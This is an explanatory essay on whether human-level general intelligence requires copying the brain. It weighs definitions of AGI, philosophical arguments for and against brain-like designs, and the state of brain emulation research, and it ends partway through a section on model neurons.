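# Does human-level AI require copying the brain, and how broad must it be?

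## What does it mean to say that general intelligence needs a brain?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do about as wide a range of mental work as a person can, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. People have compared it to the brain from the start. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, to describe systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". For a long time the human brain was also the only known example of general intelligence. Some people have inferred from this that a generally intelligent machine would have to copy the brain, or at least follow its design. A more modest inference is that the machine would need the brain's abilities, however it acquired them. These conclusions need different evidence, and an argument for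 one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

### Brains and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre to other cells. A synapse is the junction between two neurons. At most synapses, a spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 257 billion for an elephant, so the number of neurons alone cannot explain human intelligence. Synapses far outnumber neurons. One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

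A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. So far, complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. A connectome shows the wiring at one moment, but in a living brain synapses keep strengthening, weakening, appearing and vanishing. These changes, called plasticity, store learning and memory.

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function:

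y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and y is the unit's output. The weights correspond roughly to synaptic strengths. *Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1958. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

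A large language model is a very large artificial neural network that developers first train to predict the next word or word-fragment in a text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and work through problems. They don't use a map of anyone's brain at any step. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that predicting words well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

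### General at what?

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which adds that no test is generally accepted. From here on, human-level general intelligence means the ability to learn and perform about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as people can, about as well. This definition combines learning and performing, which rival definitions separate.

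Many definitions of general intelligence are based on the range of tasks a system can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the theory behind modern intelligence tests, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weights them equally. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use a different list of ten and propose comparing a machine with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They include the control of a body or robot, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill because they want to measure the mind and not its actuators.

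OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines AGI in economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a much higher bar in one respect, because no well-educated adult outperforms other people at most jobs, but a lower one in another, because a machine could meet this definition without having any of the abilities that nobody pays for.

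Then there is skill at learning. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles for testing AI, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill and that enough training data can buy skill without any general ability to reason, a point that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its test puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of moves it needs with the number people need. (The best models now score 97 to 100 per cent, by ARC Prize's count of November 2026, though the organisation has cautioned that a perfect score would not prove AGI.)

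Overmann argues that children have the same general intelligence as adults but have had less training data. A bright ten-year-old would meet a standard based on learning but not one based on what an educated adult can do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, take the other side. They point out that a chess master who needed ten years of learning plays just as well as one who needed a single year. That seems right about chess, where the task stays the same, but it is less persuasive for a job whose tasks keep changing, because a slow learner never catches up.

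Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only when AGI was defined by performance. It failed when AGI was defined by psychometric profile or by skill at learning. Under an economic definition, it could not be decided without data on how much labour AI had replaced. The systems have improved a great deal since, but people who measure different things can still disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

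Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to the whole enterprise because people are not general either. They observe that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has replied that the brain, like a computer, is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are probably right about that, but it is a weaker objection to a definition that openly uses the human range as its yardstick and makes no claim about all possible problems.

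### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008, distinguish between simulating a brain and emulating it. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing those causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Whole brain emulation means emulating an entire brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons.

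Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The language model falls short because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and a great many different brains could have written the same pages.

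The example shows that the diary model is not a copy of the writer, but it does not show that the model is unintelligent. Another person with a healthy brain would also fail to recall the writer's childhood. Zanichelli and colleagues do expect such a model to perform badly in new situations, which is a matter of intelligence. But a diary records very little, and only tests can show how well a model performs in new situations after training on a large part of everything people have written.

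Emulation also comes in degrees. A model may have accurate wiring but no plasticity, or realistic neurons but none of the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a minimum that a model must meet on several such scales to count as an emulation. A model that meets it may still be a poor emulation, because how faithfully it predicts the real brain is measured separately.

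### Three claims and how to refute them

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes three routes to AGI: programmers devise it from scratch, borrow key features of the brain's architecture, or scan a particular person's brain and run the resulting model on a computer. The claim that general intelligence needs a brain can mean that only some of these routes can produce AGI, or it can mean something unrelated to the choice of route.

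- **The copying claim:** only a faithful copy of a brain will do.
- **The design claim:** only a design built on the brain's principles will do, though it need not copy any particular brain.
- **The breadth claim:** any general system needs the brain's range of abilities (language, mathematics, vision, spatial maps, movement), joined up as the brain joins them.

Anyone who accepts the copying claim must also accept the design claim, because a faithful copy of a brain works on the brain's principles. The breadth claim is independent of both. An engineer may think that brain scans are not useful and that neurons are a poor model for software, and still hold that a general machine must see, talk, calculate, navigate and use its hands, all for a single task. Burnell and colleagues hold a milder version of this view. They draw their list of abilities from research on people and expect a serious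 weakness in any of them to rule out some tasks that most people can do, but they allow that a system may not need every sense, and they take no position on the mechanism. One can also hold the copying claim without the breadth claim, because a faithful copy of the brain of someone blind from birth would lack sight and presumably be as intelligent as the original.

A single machine with human-level general intelligence, built without copying a brain, would refute the claim that such intelligence requires copying one. A successful brain emulation would not support the claim, because it would show only that copying is sufficient, not that it is necessary.

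Some philosophers would not accept that test, because they do not think performance settles whether something is intelligent. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin argues that a vast look-up table could in principle give all the right typed answers without any intelligence, so it matters whether a machine gets its answers in a way appropriately similar to ours. Maudlin does not ask for a copy of a brain. But anyone who defines intelligence as requiring brain-like causes makes the copying claim true by definition, and nothing a machine can do would count against it.

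A generally intelligent system that did not work on the brain's principles would refute the design claim. Testing the claim requires specifying those principles in advance. Otherwise, a defender could call any successful network brain-like, since artificial neural networks already have something like synapses. Overmann proposes five principles: neurons that exchange all-or-nothing signals, learning rules that act locally, processing in which only failed predictions travel up the hierarchy, constant updating of the system's model of the world, and computing resources that shift to where they are needed. On this view, copying cellular detail is not sufficient. Overmann presents the principles as an engineering strategy and concedes that conventional networks may pass tests of capability without them. If they were treated as requirements, a single general system without them would refute the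 claim.

Part of the breadth claim is trivial. If general intelligence means coping with the human range of tasks, then we don't need an experiment to show that a machine that cannot see will fail at the tasks that consist of seeing. The version worth testing is that a missing ability damages the others, so that a mind without vision or a sense of space, for example, could not reason and learn normally in other domains. A person or machine that lacked the ability but performed normally everywhere else would refute it. The requirement that abilities be joined "as the brain joins them" is easier to refute. A system with the full range of abilities could combine them as well as people do through a quite different internal arrangement, in which case general intelligence would still depend on the range but not on the brain's way of connecting it.

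### Breadth, integration and transfer

Someone assembling a bookcase from printed instructions has to read, recognise the parts, count the bolts, picture a panel upside down and turn a hex key. *Breadth* is the range of domains in which a person or system is competent, and an examiner could test it here by testing each of these abilities separately.

*Cross-domain integration* is the combined use of information and skills from several domains in one task. For example, someone assembling furniture may have a drawing that shows a panel with its holes on the left, while the real panel is lying face down. The builder has to match the two, work out which way to turn the panel, turn it, feel that a bolt has not caught and go back to the drawing to find out why. A person could do well on separate tests of reading, counting, mental rotation and dexterity and still put a shelf in backwards.

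*Transfer* is improvement in one domain caused by learning in another. For example, building a few bookcases might make someone better at following a sewing pattern, whereas building the next bookcase faster is only the result of practice. To show transfer, researchers also need to compare the builder with similar people who never built the bookcases, since the builder might have improved at sewing patterns anyway.

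A machine could have any one of these without the others. An essay in The Gradient argues that engineers have built multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data such as text and images, by gluing the modalities together into something that appears general. The result, it argues, will not plan movements or coordinate with other people at a human level. Separate scores for text and images cannot settle whether that is true, so Burnell and colleagues would test each combination of senses as well as each sense alone. Chollet's worry about purchased skill is closer to the question of transfer. A developer with enough money could buy fresh training data for one domain after another and end up with a broad system in which learning one thing never helped with another.

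### Why consciousness is a different question

Intelligence concerns what a system can learn and do, whereas consciousness concerns whether it has experiences, such as pain or the look of red. People often confuse the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many who say "AGI" now mean either superhuman intelligence or something like having a soul. Goldfeder and colleagues describe a view on which a machine could pass every test of performance and still only simulate intelligence, because it felt nothing. They set the view aside because it offers no test that a machine could fail. A machine that reached human-level general intelligence without copying the brain would refute the claim that copying is necessary, even if it had no experiences. A machine that suffered but could learn nothing would have no bearing on that claim. Consciousness becomes relevant only if someone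 argues that some kind of thinking requires it, and they should then be able to name a task that an unconscious machine will fail.

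## Do the arguments that only a brain-like machine can be generally intelligent succeed?

### The only working example

The simplest argument for copying the brain starts from its long standing as the only known case of general intelligence:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
2. We know of nothing else that is.
3. So a generally intelligent machine must copy the brain, or at least work in the same way.

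Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017) makes a softer version of the argument. It reports on a panel discussion with the physicist Max Tegmark and Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook. The reporter, Dan Robitzski, concludes that AI needs some basis in biology because programmers have no other model to look to, but he does not call for an exact copy. Tegmark calls too much attachment to the brain "carbon chauvinism".

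Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A working brain proves that some arrangement of matter is sufficient for general intelligence, and it gives us good reason to expect that an exact enough copy would be generally intelligent too. But it doesn't show which of the brain's features general intelligence requires. The brain also runs on sugar, assembles itself in the womb and repairs itself for decades, and hardly anyone would call those requirements. To get from "the only example has this feature" to "anything intelligent must have it", we would need a separate reason to think the feature matters. The argument does support looking to the brain first.

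### Copying without understanding

That advice is most useful to people who don't know what they are looking for, which is roughly our position with intelligence. Hence a second argument:

1. Nobody has a theory of intelligence good enough to build from.
2. Copying a brain does not require one.
3. Every other route does.
4. So copying is the only route open to us.

Anders Sandberg, Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson claimed that emulating the brain is the more predictable route to human-level AI, which is weaker than claiming that it is the only route. Sandberg and Bostrom made a careful case in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. As Mandelbaum (2022) reports in *Everything and More*, they thought emulation had a well-defined goal that engineers might reach by extending current technology, whereas AI research had no "clear metric" of its distance from success. Sandberg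 later wrote that "total understanding of the brain is not needed", only an understanding of the parts and how they interact. Hanson compares the job to moving an old program to a new computer. An engineer writes an emulator that imitates the old machine's basic instructions, and the program then runs even if nobody remembers how it works.

Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, disputes Hanson's comparison. An emulator is worth writing because it is much simpler than the programs it will run. Tyler argues that most of a brain's complexity is in its small parts and the environment, that its large-scale structure mostly organises itself out of them, and that its hardware and software are mixed together. If that is right, copying a brain still requires a great deal of understanding of cells, though not of thought.

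The first premise may hold in a stronger form than its defenders need. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* (2023) that under certain conditions nobody could ever explain the mind in terms of the brain's parts, even if the mind is entirely physical. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (2025), Ozkirli extends this concern to attempts to match behaviour with brain measurements.

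But the argument depends on the false premise that every other route needs a theory of intelligence. Evolution produced intelligence without one, through random variation and selection. Training an artificial network is similar, because engineers don't have to know what any weight will end up doing. They do need to know enough to choose a suitable network, data and measure of error, but that is much less than a theory of intelligence.

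Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, makes a more modest version of the no-theory argument. If computing clusters costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion do not produce AGI, building bigger ones will probably not be worth the money, and progress will depend on new ideas that may have to come from the brain. Koene wants to get those ideas from emulations of scanned brain circuits, because ordinary neuroscience mostly finds correlations. Koene cites a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running three old video games. The methods did not reveal how the chip processes information, although its designers understood it completely. Watching a system run a few of its programs is thus a poor way to discover its high-level functions.

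This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to work out the brain's design from recordings, but much less of a problem for training. A language model does not have to find the mechanism that people use, because any mechanism that handles new cases will do. This holds even though the model also learns by observation, from human text that many different mechanisms could have produced.

### Minds that no computer could match

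In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. If such a system is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that it cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose turned this theorem into an argument about minds:

1. Everything that a given computer program can prove belongs to some formal system.
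2. If that system is consistent, there is a true statement that it cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that the statement is true.
4. So no program can match the mathematician.

*Learning in brain and machine* takes the argument to suggest that the mind is not a formal logical system, and criticizes AI researchers for continuing to build logical models of it. The argument's weak point is its claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. Gödel's construction guarantees this only if the system is consistent, so the mathematician would have to know that it is. That may be reasonable for a short list of axioms, but nobody could be sure of the consistency of a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician believes, mistakes included. A person can establish only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that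 too. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were both concerned about arguments of this kind that assume human infallibility.

As Guerzhoy (2026) explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some broader sense, though not the kind that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. He does not conclude that thought is beyond physics, and a machine that used the right physics might then be able to think.

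Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion by a different path in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps, which in outline are these:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
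4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that general intelligence requires copying the brain, and argue that no machine will ever be generally intelligent because the brain is too hard to model. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. AI researchers mostly want a system whose abilities fall within the human range, whether or not it works like the brain. If emulating the brain is not the only way to build such a system, the difficulty of modelling the brain doesn't rule it out.

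Rapaport also doubts the mathematical step. "Nobody can model complex systems" might mean that no known method works or that no method could ever work. Landgrebe and Smith need the second reading, but most of their evidence supports the first. They cite the halting problem as a true mathematical impossibility. Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about brains, and they rely on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. They also demand too much when they ask for a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, since human drivers have never met that standard.

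They wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. That claim already looks doubtful. Rapaport remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gave such replies already, though without understanding them.

### Learning human behaviour from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that thinking is a form of computation. They deny that anyone can build a human-like or human-level mind in practice, and they offer a proof. In outline:

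1. To build such a mind by machine learning, an engineer must find a program that behaves like people, using samples of what people do.
2. No method can solve this problem in a feasible amount of time, even under ideal conditions.
3. So nobody will build such a mind this way in the foreseeable future.

Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs, each made up of a situation and something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia must find an algorithm A, no longer than some fixed limit, that does a little better than guessing:

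Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn at random, A(s) is what the algorithm does in it, Bₛ is the set of things people might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. Pure guessing would score |Bₛ| / |B|, which is 1 per cent if ten behaviours out of a thousand are human-like. The algorithm has to beat that score by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as the length n of the situations grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, but the chance of success may also shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

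The proof uses a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable, which means, roughly, that the time needed to solve it grows unmanageably fast as the puzzle gets larger. The solver can draw any number of examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit label. It must determine whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the best resulting algorithm on fresh examples. If that algorithm beat chance, a program that predicts every label would have to exist. If it didn't, there would almost certainly be no such program. This would solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly. Since that is impossible, no such learning method can exist.

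In a reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy accepts the reasoning about the puzzle but denies that it applies to human behaviour. The strings and labels can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. Human behaviour is much more orderly; chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on Hirahara's strings, and the proof does not rule out such a method.

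Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The steps of the proof stay the same, but its conclusion is now false, because neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The same steps would also "prove" that no machine can learn to sort pictures into dark and bright. The argument therefore depends on an unstated premise, that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest pattern a computer could generate.

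Van Rooij and colleagues might be able to repair the proof using their claim that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If that is true, the record of human behaviour might contain patterns as hard to learn as Hirahara's. Guerzhoy answers that it is far from obvious that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. When they use paper, their written steps may enter the data and make the learning easier. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open mathematically, and the performance of actual systems is better evidence.

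Guerzhoy's later paper adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process can feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either we are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident or the widely held assumptions behind such hardness results are wrong. This argument works well against van Rooij and colleagues' sweeping claim that making minds is intractable, but less well against their theorem, because the theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour, which evolution did not do.

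Dr Ingenia's problem also differs from AGI in what counts as success. An algorithm solves the problem by doing what people would do, but human-level general intelligence means doing about as *well* as they do. A chess program that always beats its human opponents may play very few human-like moves. So even a sound proof that nobody can build a machine that imitates people would leave open whether a machine could perform as well as they do.

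### Does the material matter?

In 1980, John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined someone in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by matching shapes according to a rulebook. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them. Searle reasoned that computers also just manipulate symbols by formal rules. He held that brains understand because of the causal powers of their biology, so a machine that understands must have equivalent causal powers and not merely the right program. Searle did not object to the idea that machines could think, and Rapaport quotes a remark that our bodies and brains are themselves machines.

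Searle's argument depends on the step from "formal symbol manipulation" to "no understanding". Rapaport holds that for some processes, including thinking, a detailed enough emulation is the real thing. A computer that simulates someone adding 7 and 5 really does add them, even though a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Whoever is right, Searle stipulates that the room gives perfect answers, so his thought experiment doesn't show that a computer must fall short if intelligence is a matter of what a system can learn and do.

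A related argument might connect biology to intelligence through motivation. Mandelbaum considers the philosopher Ned Block's biological theory, on which consciousness requires the specific machinery of our nervous system. If that is true, and if wanting something involves feeling a certain way, then an emulation on a computer would want nothing and so do nothing of its own accord. It might not even have beliefs, if beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to produce action. This argument does predict a failure that one could look for, since a faithful emulation would just sit there. Mandelbaum doesn't endorse the biological theory, but thinks it is a serious enough possibility to justify scepticism about emulation.

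The problem is worse for emulation than for other kinds of AI. Emulation is attractive partly because nobody has to design the copy's goals. Engineers who train a system from scratch supply its objective, and Mandelbaum accepts that cars and calculators do things without wanting anything, because people designed them and use them for a purpose.

Mandelbaum also points out that a wiring diagram leaves out the brain's chemistry. Drugs can cause sleep or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections, and in the roundworm *C. elegans* chemical signals affect every neuron and synapse. This makes emulation harder, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires those chemicals, since a model can represent what a chemical does to a neuron without containing the chemical.

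Several of these arguments also count against brain emulation, because an emulation is a computer program. If Lucas and Penrose are right that no program can match a mathematician, then a program that reproduces the mathematician's neurons can't either. Landgrebe and Smith say that emulation is impossible. Searle considered a program that simulates every firing neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain and denied that it would understand Chinese. Anyone persuaded by these arguments would have reason to give up on emulating brains on ordinary computers and perhaps try to grow a brain, or build a device with the relevant physics or biology.

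The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is different because it concerns finding a program from samples of behaviour, while a brain scan also shows the brain's internal structure. If the theorem did apply to people, copying the brain might be one of the few remaining ways to build human-level AI, although they conclude more broadly that remaking human minds is infeasible.

### One problem, many solutions

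Refuting these arguments does not prove that a different kind of machine could be generally intelligent. The best-known philosophical reason to think one could is *multiple realizability*, the thesis that the same psychological state can occur in many kinds of physical structure. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor are its classic defenders. On their view, a state is a belief because of its role. Perception causes it, it serves as a premise in reasoning, and together with desires it leads to action. A creature with a silicon brain could have states that play the same role, so it could have beliefs.

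Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate the idea with sorting. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly and swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each into its place among those already sorted. A computer, a brain, a system of water pipes or a group of people passing cards can carry out either method.

This example includes both the same method in a new material (bubble sort in water pipes) and a different method for the same problem. Only the second kind of variety counts against the design claim. If intelligence can likewise be moved to a new material, a machine doesn't need living cells, but it might still need the brain's methods. Emulation itself relies on this first kind of variety, since it moves the brain's processes onto computer chips.

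The neuroscientist David Marr drew this distinction more generally with three levels of explanation. The *computational* level specifies the problem that a system solves, the *algorithmic* level specifies the procedure, and the *implementation* level specifies the physical parts that carry it out. The copying claim requires a machine to match the brain at all three levels, down to some degree of biological detail. The design claim is mainly about the algorithmic level. The breadth claim is mostly about the computational level, because it concerns which problems a general system must be able to solve. But it also involves the algorithmic level, because it requires the system's abilities to be joined as they are in the brain.

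None of this guarantees that general intelligence can be achieved in as many ways as sorting can. Sorting is an easy problem with many efficient solutions. A much harder problem might have very few that run in a reasonable time, and the brain's might be the only one. Nor does it follow that everything about the mind depends on role alone. Mandelbaum finds that plausible for belief but much less plausible for the experience of seeing green. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that minds are multiply realizable in principle, but deny that anyone can feasibly build one.

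### Replacing the parts

Hanson and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes make the more practical argument that if a part of the brain does something useful, engineers only need to know how its outputs depend on its inputs in order to write ordinary code that does the same job, however strange the biology.

Byrnes's example is a small cluster of neurons in crustaceans that produces a steady rhythm. After decades of research, nobody has fully explained how it works, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. Hanson points to artificial ears, which already serve large numbers of people without modelling the ear's tissue in detail. He adds that people still function fairly well after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug, which suggests that most of the brain's physical detail does not affect its main functions.

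This is a good argument against the copying claim for any part whose function we know. But we know least about the functions of the parts that matter most for thinking, and Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor shows how hard it can be to discover such functions by observation. The ear is an easier case, because engineers can measure the incoming sound and know roughly what signals the nerve should receive. Byrnes allows that some instincts may have no tidy description, although they may also matter less for intelligence.

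The argument also does not refute the design claim. If engineers replaced every part of the brain with code that did the same job, the result would contain no model of a neuron, but it would still be a brain-inspired design because it would keep the brain's division of labour and the connections between the parts. To refute the design claim, someone would have to get the same overall abilities from a different set of parts.

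### Birds and aeroplanes

Engineers seem to have achieved flight without copying the details of how animals fly. As the computer scientist Edward Fredkin said, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Tegmark gives the example of Clément Ader, who modelled his flying machines on bats. According to Scienceline, Ader covered several hundred metres in a largely uncontrollable craft. The Wright brothers instead studied flight itself, built wind tunnels and tested what worked. Tyler concludes that nature proved flight was possible and gave engineers some inspiration, but did not supply the details they used. Tyler adds that submarines are not much like fish and that water filters were not made by scanning kidneys.

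The comparison shows that "every flyer must have feathers or flapping wings" does not follow from "every known flyer has them". It is less decisive about whether a machine must share the brain's underlying principles. A gliding bird and an aeroplane both stay up because air flowing over a wing produces lift. A defender of the design claim can say that intelligence has its own equivalent of lift, that the brain uses it, and that any successful machine will use it too. This is compatible with LeCun's position that engineers can take inspiration from biology without just copying it. It is also compatible with the milder programme of Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), who offer plasticity and sparse spiking as design principles for AGI but do not show that AGI is impossible without them.

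The Wrights also had an advantage over AI researchers, because they could measure lift in a wind tunnel and everyone agreed on what counted as flying. People who build AI still disagree about what general intelligence is. Aeroplanes do not do everything that birds do, such as landing on a twig or gathering their own fuel. Those gaps hardly matter for crossing an ocean, but similar gaps would matter more in a machine meant to be generally intelligent, because general intelligence by definition covers a wide range of tasks.

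Even if another design for general intelligence is possible, people might be unable to find it, just as knowing that some fifty-digit code opens a safe doesn't help a burglar find the code. Someone could therefore accept multiple realizability, the argument about parts and the aeroplane example, and still bet on emulation, because the brain is at least a design we know exists. Koene hedges in roughly this way. How good the bet is depends on what resources emulation would take and how far other methods have already got, and arguments from first principles can't settle either question.

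## What would it take to emulate a human brain, and how far has the work got?

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record what the neurons of a living brain do, map how those neurons connect, and build a running model with some kind of body. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed how far all three tasks had got by late 2025 in five species: the roundworm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. One of the five reviewers, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon Systems, a start-up that hopes to emulate human brains.

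### Recording activity

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how often each one fires or what makes it fire. Researchers need recordings from living brains to set those details in a model, and later to test it. An electrode can record single spikes with millisecond precision, but even the densest probes sample only a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging covers far more. Researchers engineer an animal's neurons to glow when calcium rises inside them, as it does after a spike, and film the glow through a microscope. They have filmed up to a million neurons at once in a mouse, just over 1 per cent of its brain, but at only two frames a second. A busy neuron can fire more than twenty times between frames.

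According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts reached about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's 300 neurons. Newer sensors that respond to voltage are fast enough to detect individual spikes. One team used them to record between a quarter and a third of a zebrafish larva's brain at 200 frames a second, but so far in only one fish.

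Larger brains are harder to record because brain tissue scatters light. Microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and most of a mouse's brain lies deeper. In people, ethics also rules out the genetic engineering used for this imaging, so researchers rely on electrodes that surgeons insert in clinical settings. One team recorded about 100 human neurons at once, roughly one in every 860 million, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole human brain at single-neuron resolution will never be possible. If they are right, anyone who emulates a human brain will have to work out what most of its neurons do from what they look like.

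### Mapping the wiring

Mapping is easier because it is done on a dead brain, so it can be done slowly. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the pictures and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It makes mistakes, such as splitting one neuron or merging two, which people have to find and correct.

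The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, took 15 years. Researchers traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens, combined data from several worms into one map and published it in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron cost about $16,500 in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Proofreading the connectome of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, took 33 person-years.

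Mammal brains are much harder to map. The largest detailed map of mouse brain still covers only a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and by January 2025 proofreaders had corrected only about 1,700 of its neurons. The largest human sample, which surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy, is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it. Experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release included 104 corrected cells.

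Two developments could make proofreading much cheaper. An AI system called PATHFINDER reportedly increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. Other researchers give each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that software can match fragments of the same cell across a gap. They swell the tissue with a gel until a light microscope can resolve the synapses. This method also preserves molecular information that electron microscopy mostly misses, such as which receptors sit at a synapse.

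### Building a running model

A common choice of model neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which follows one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

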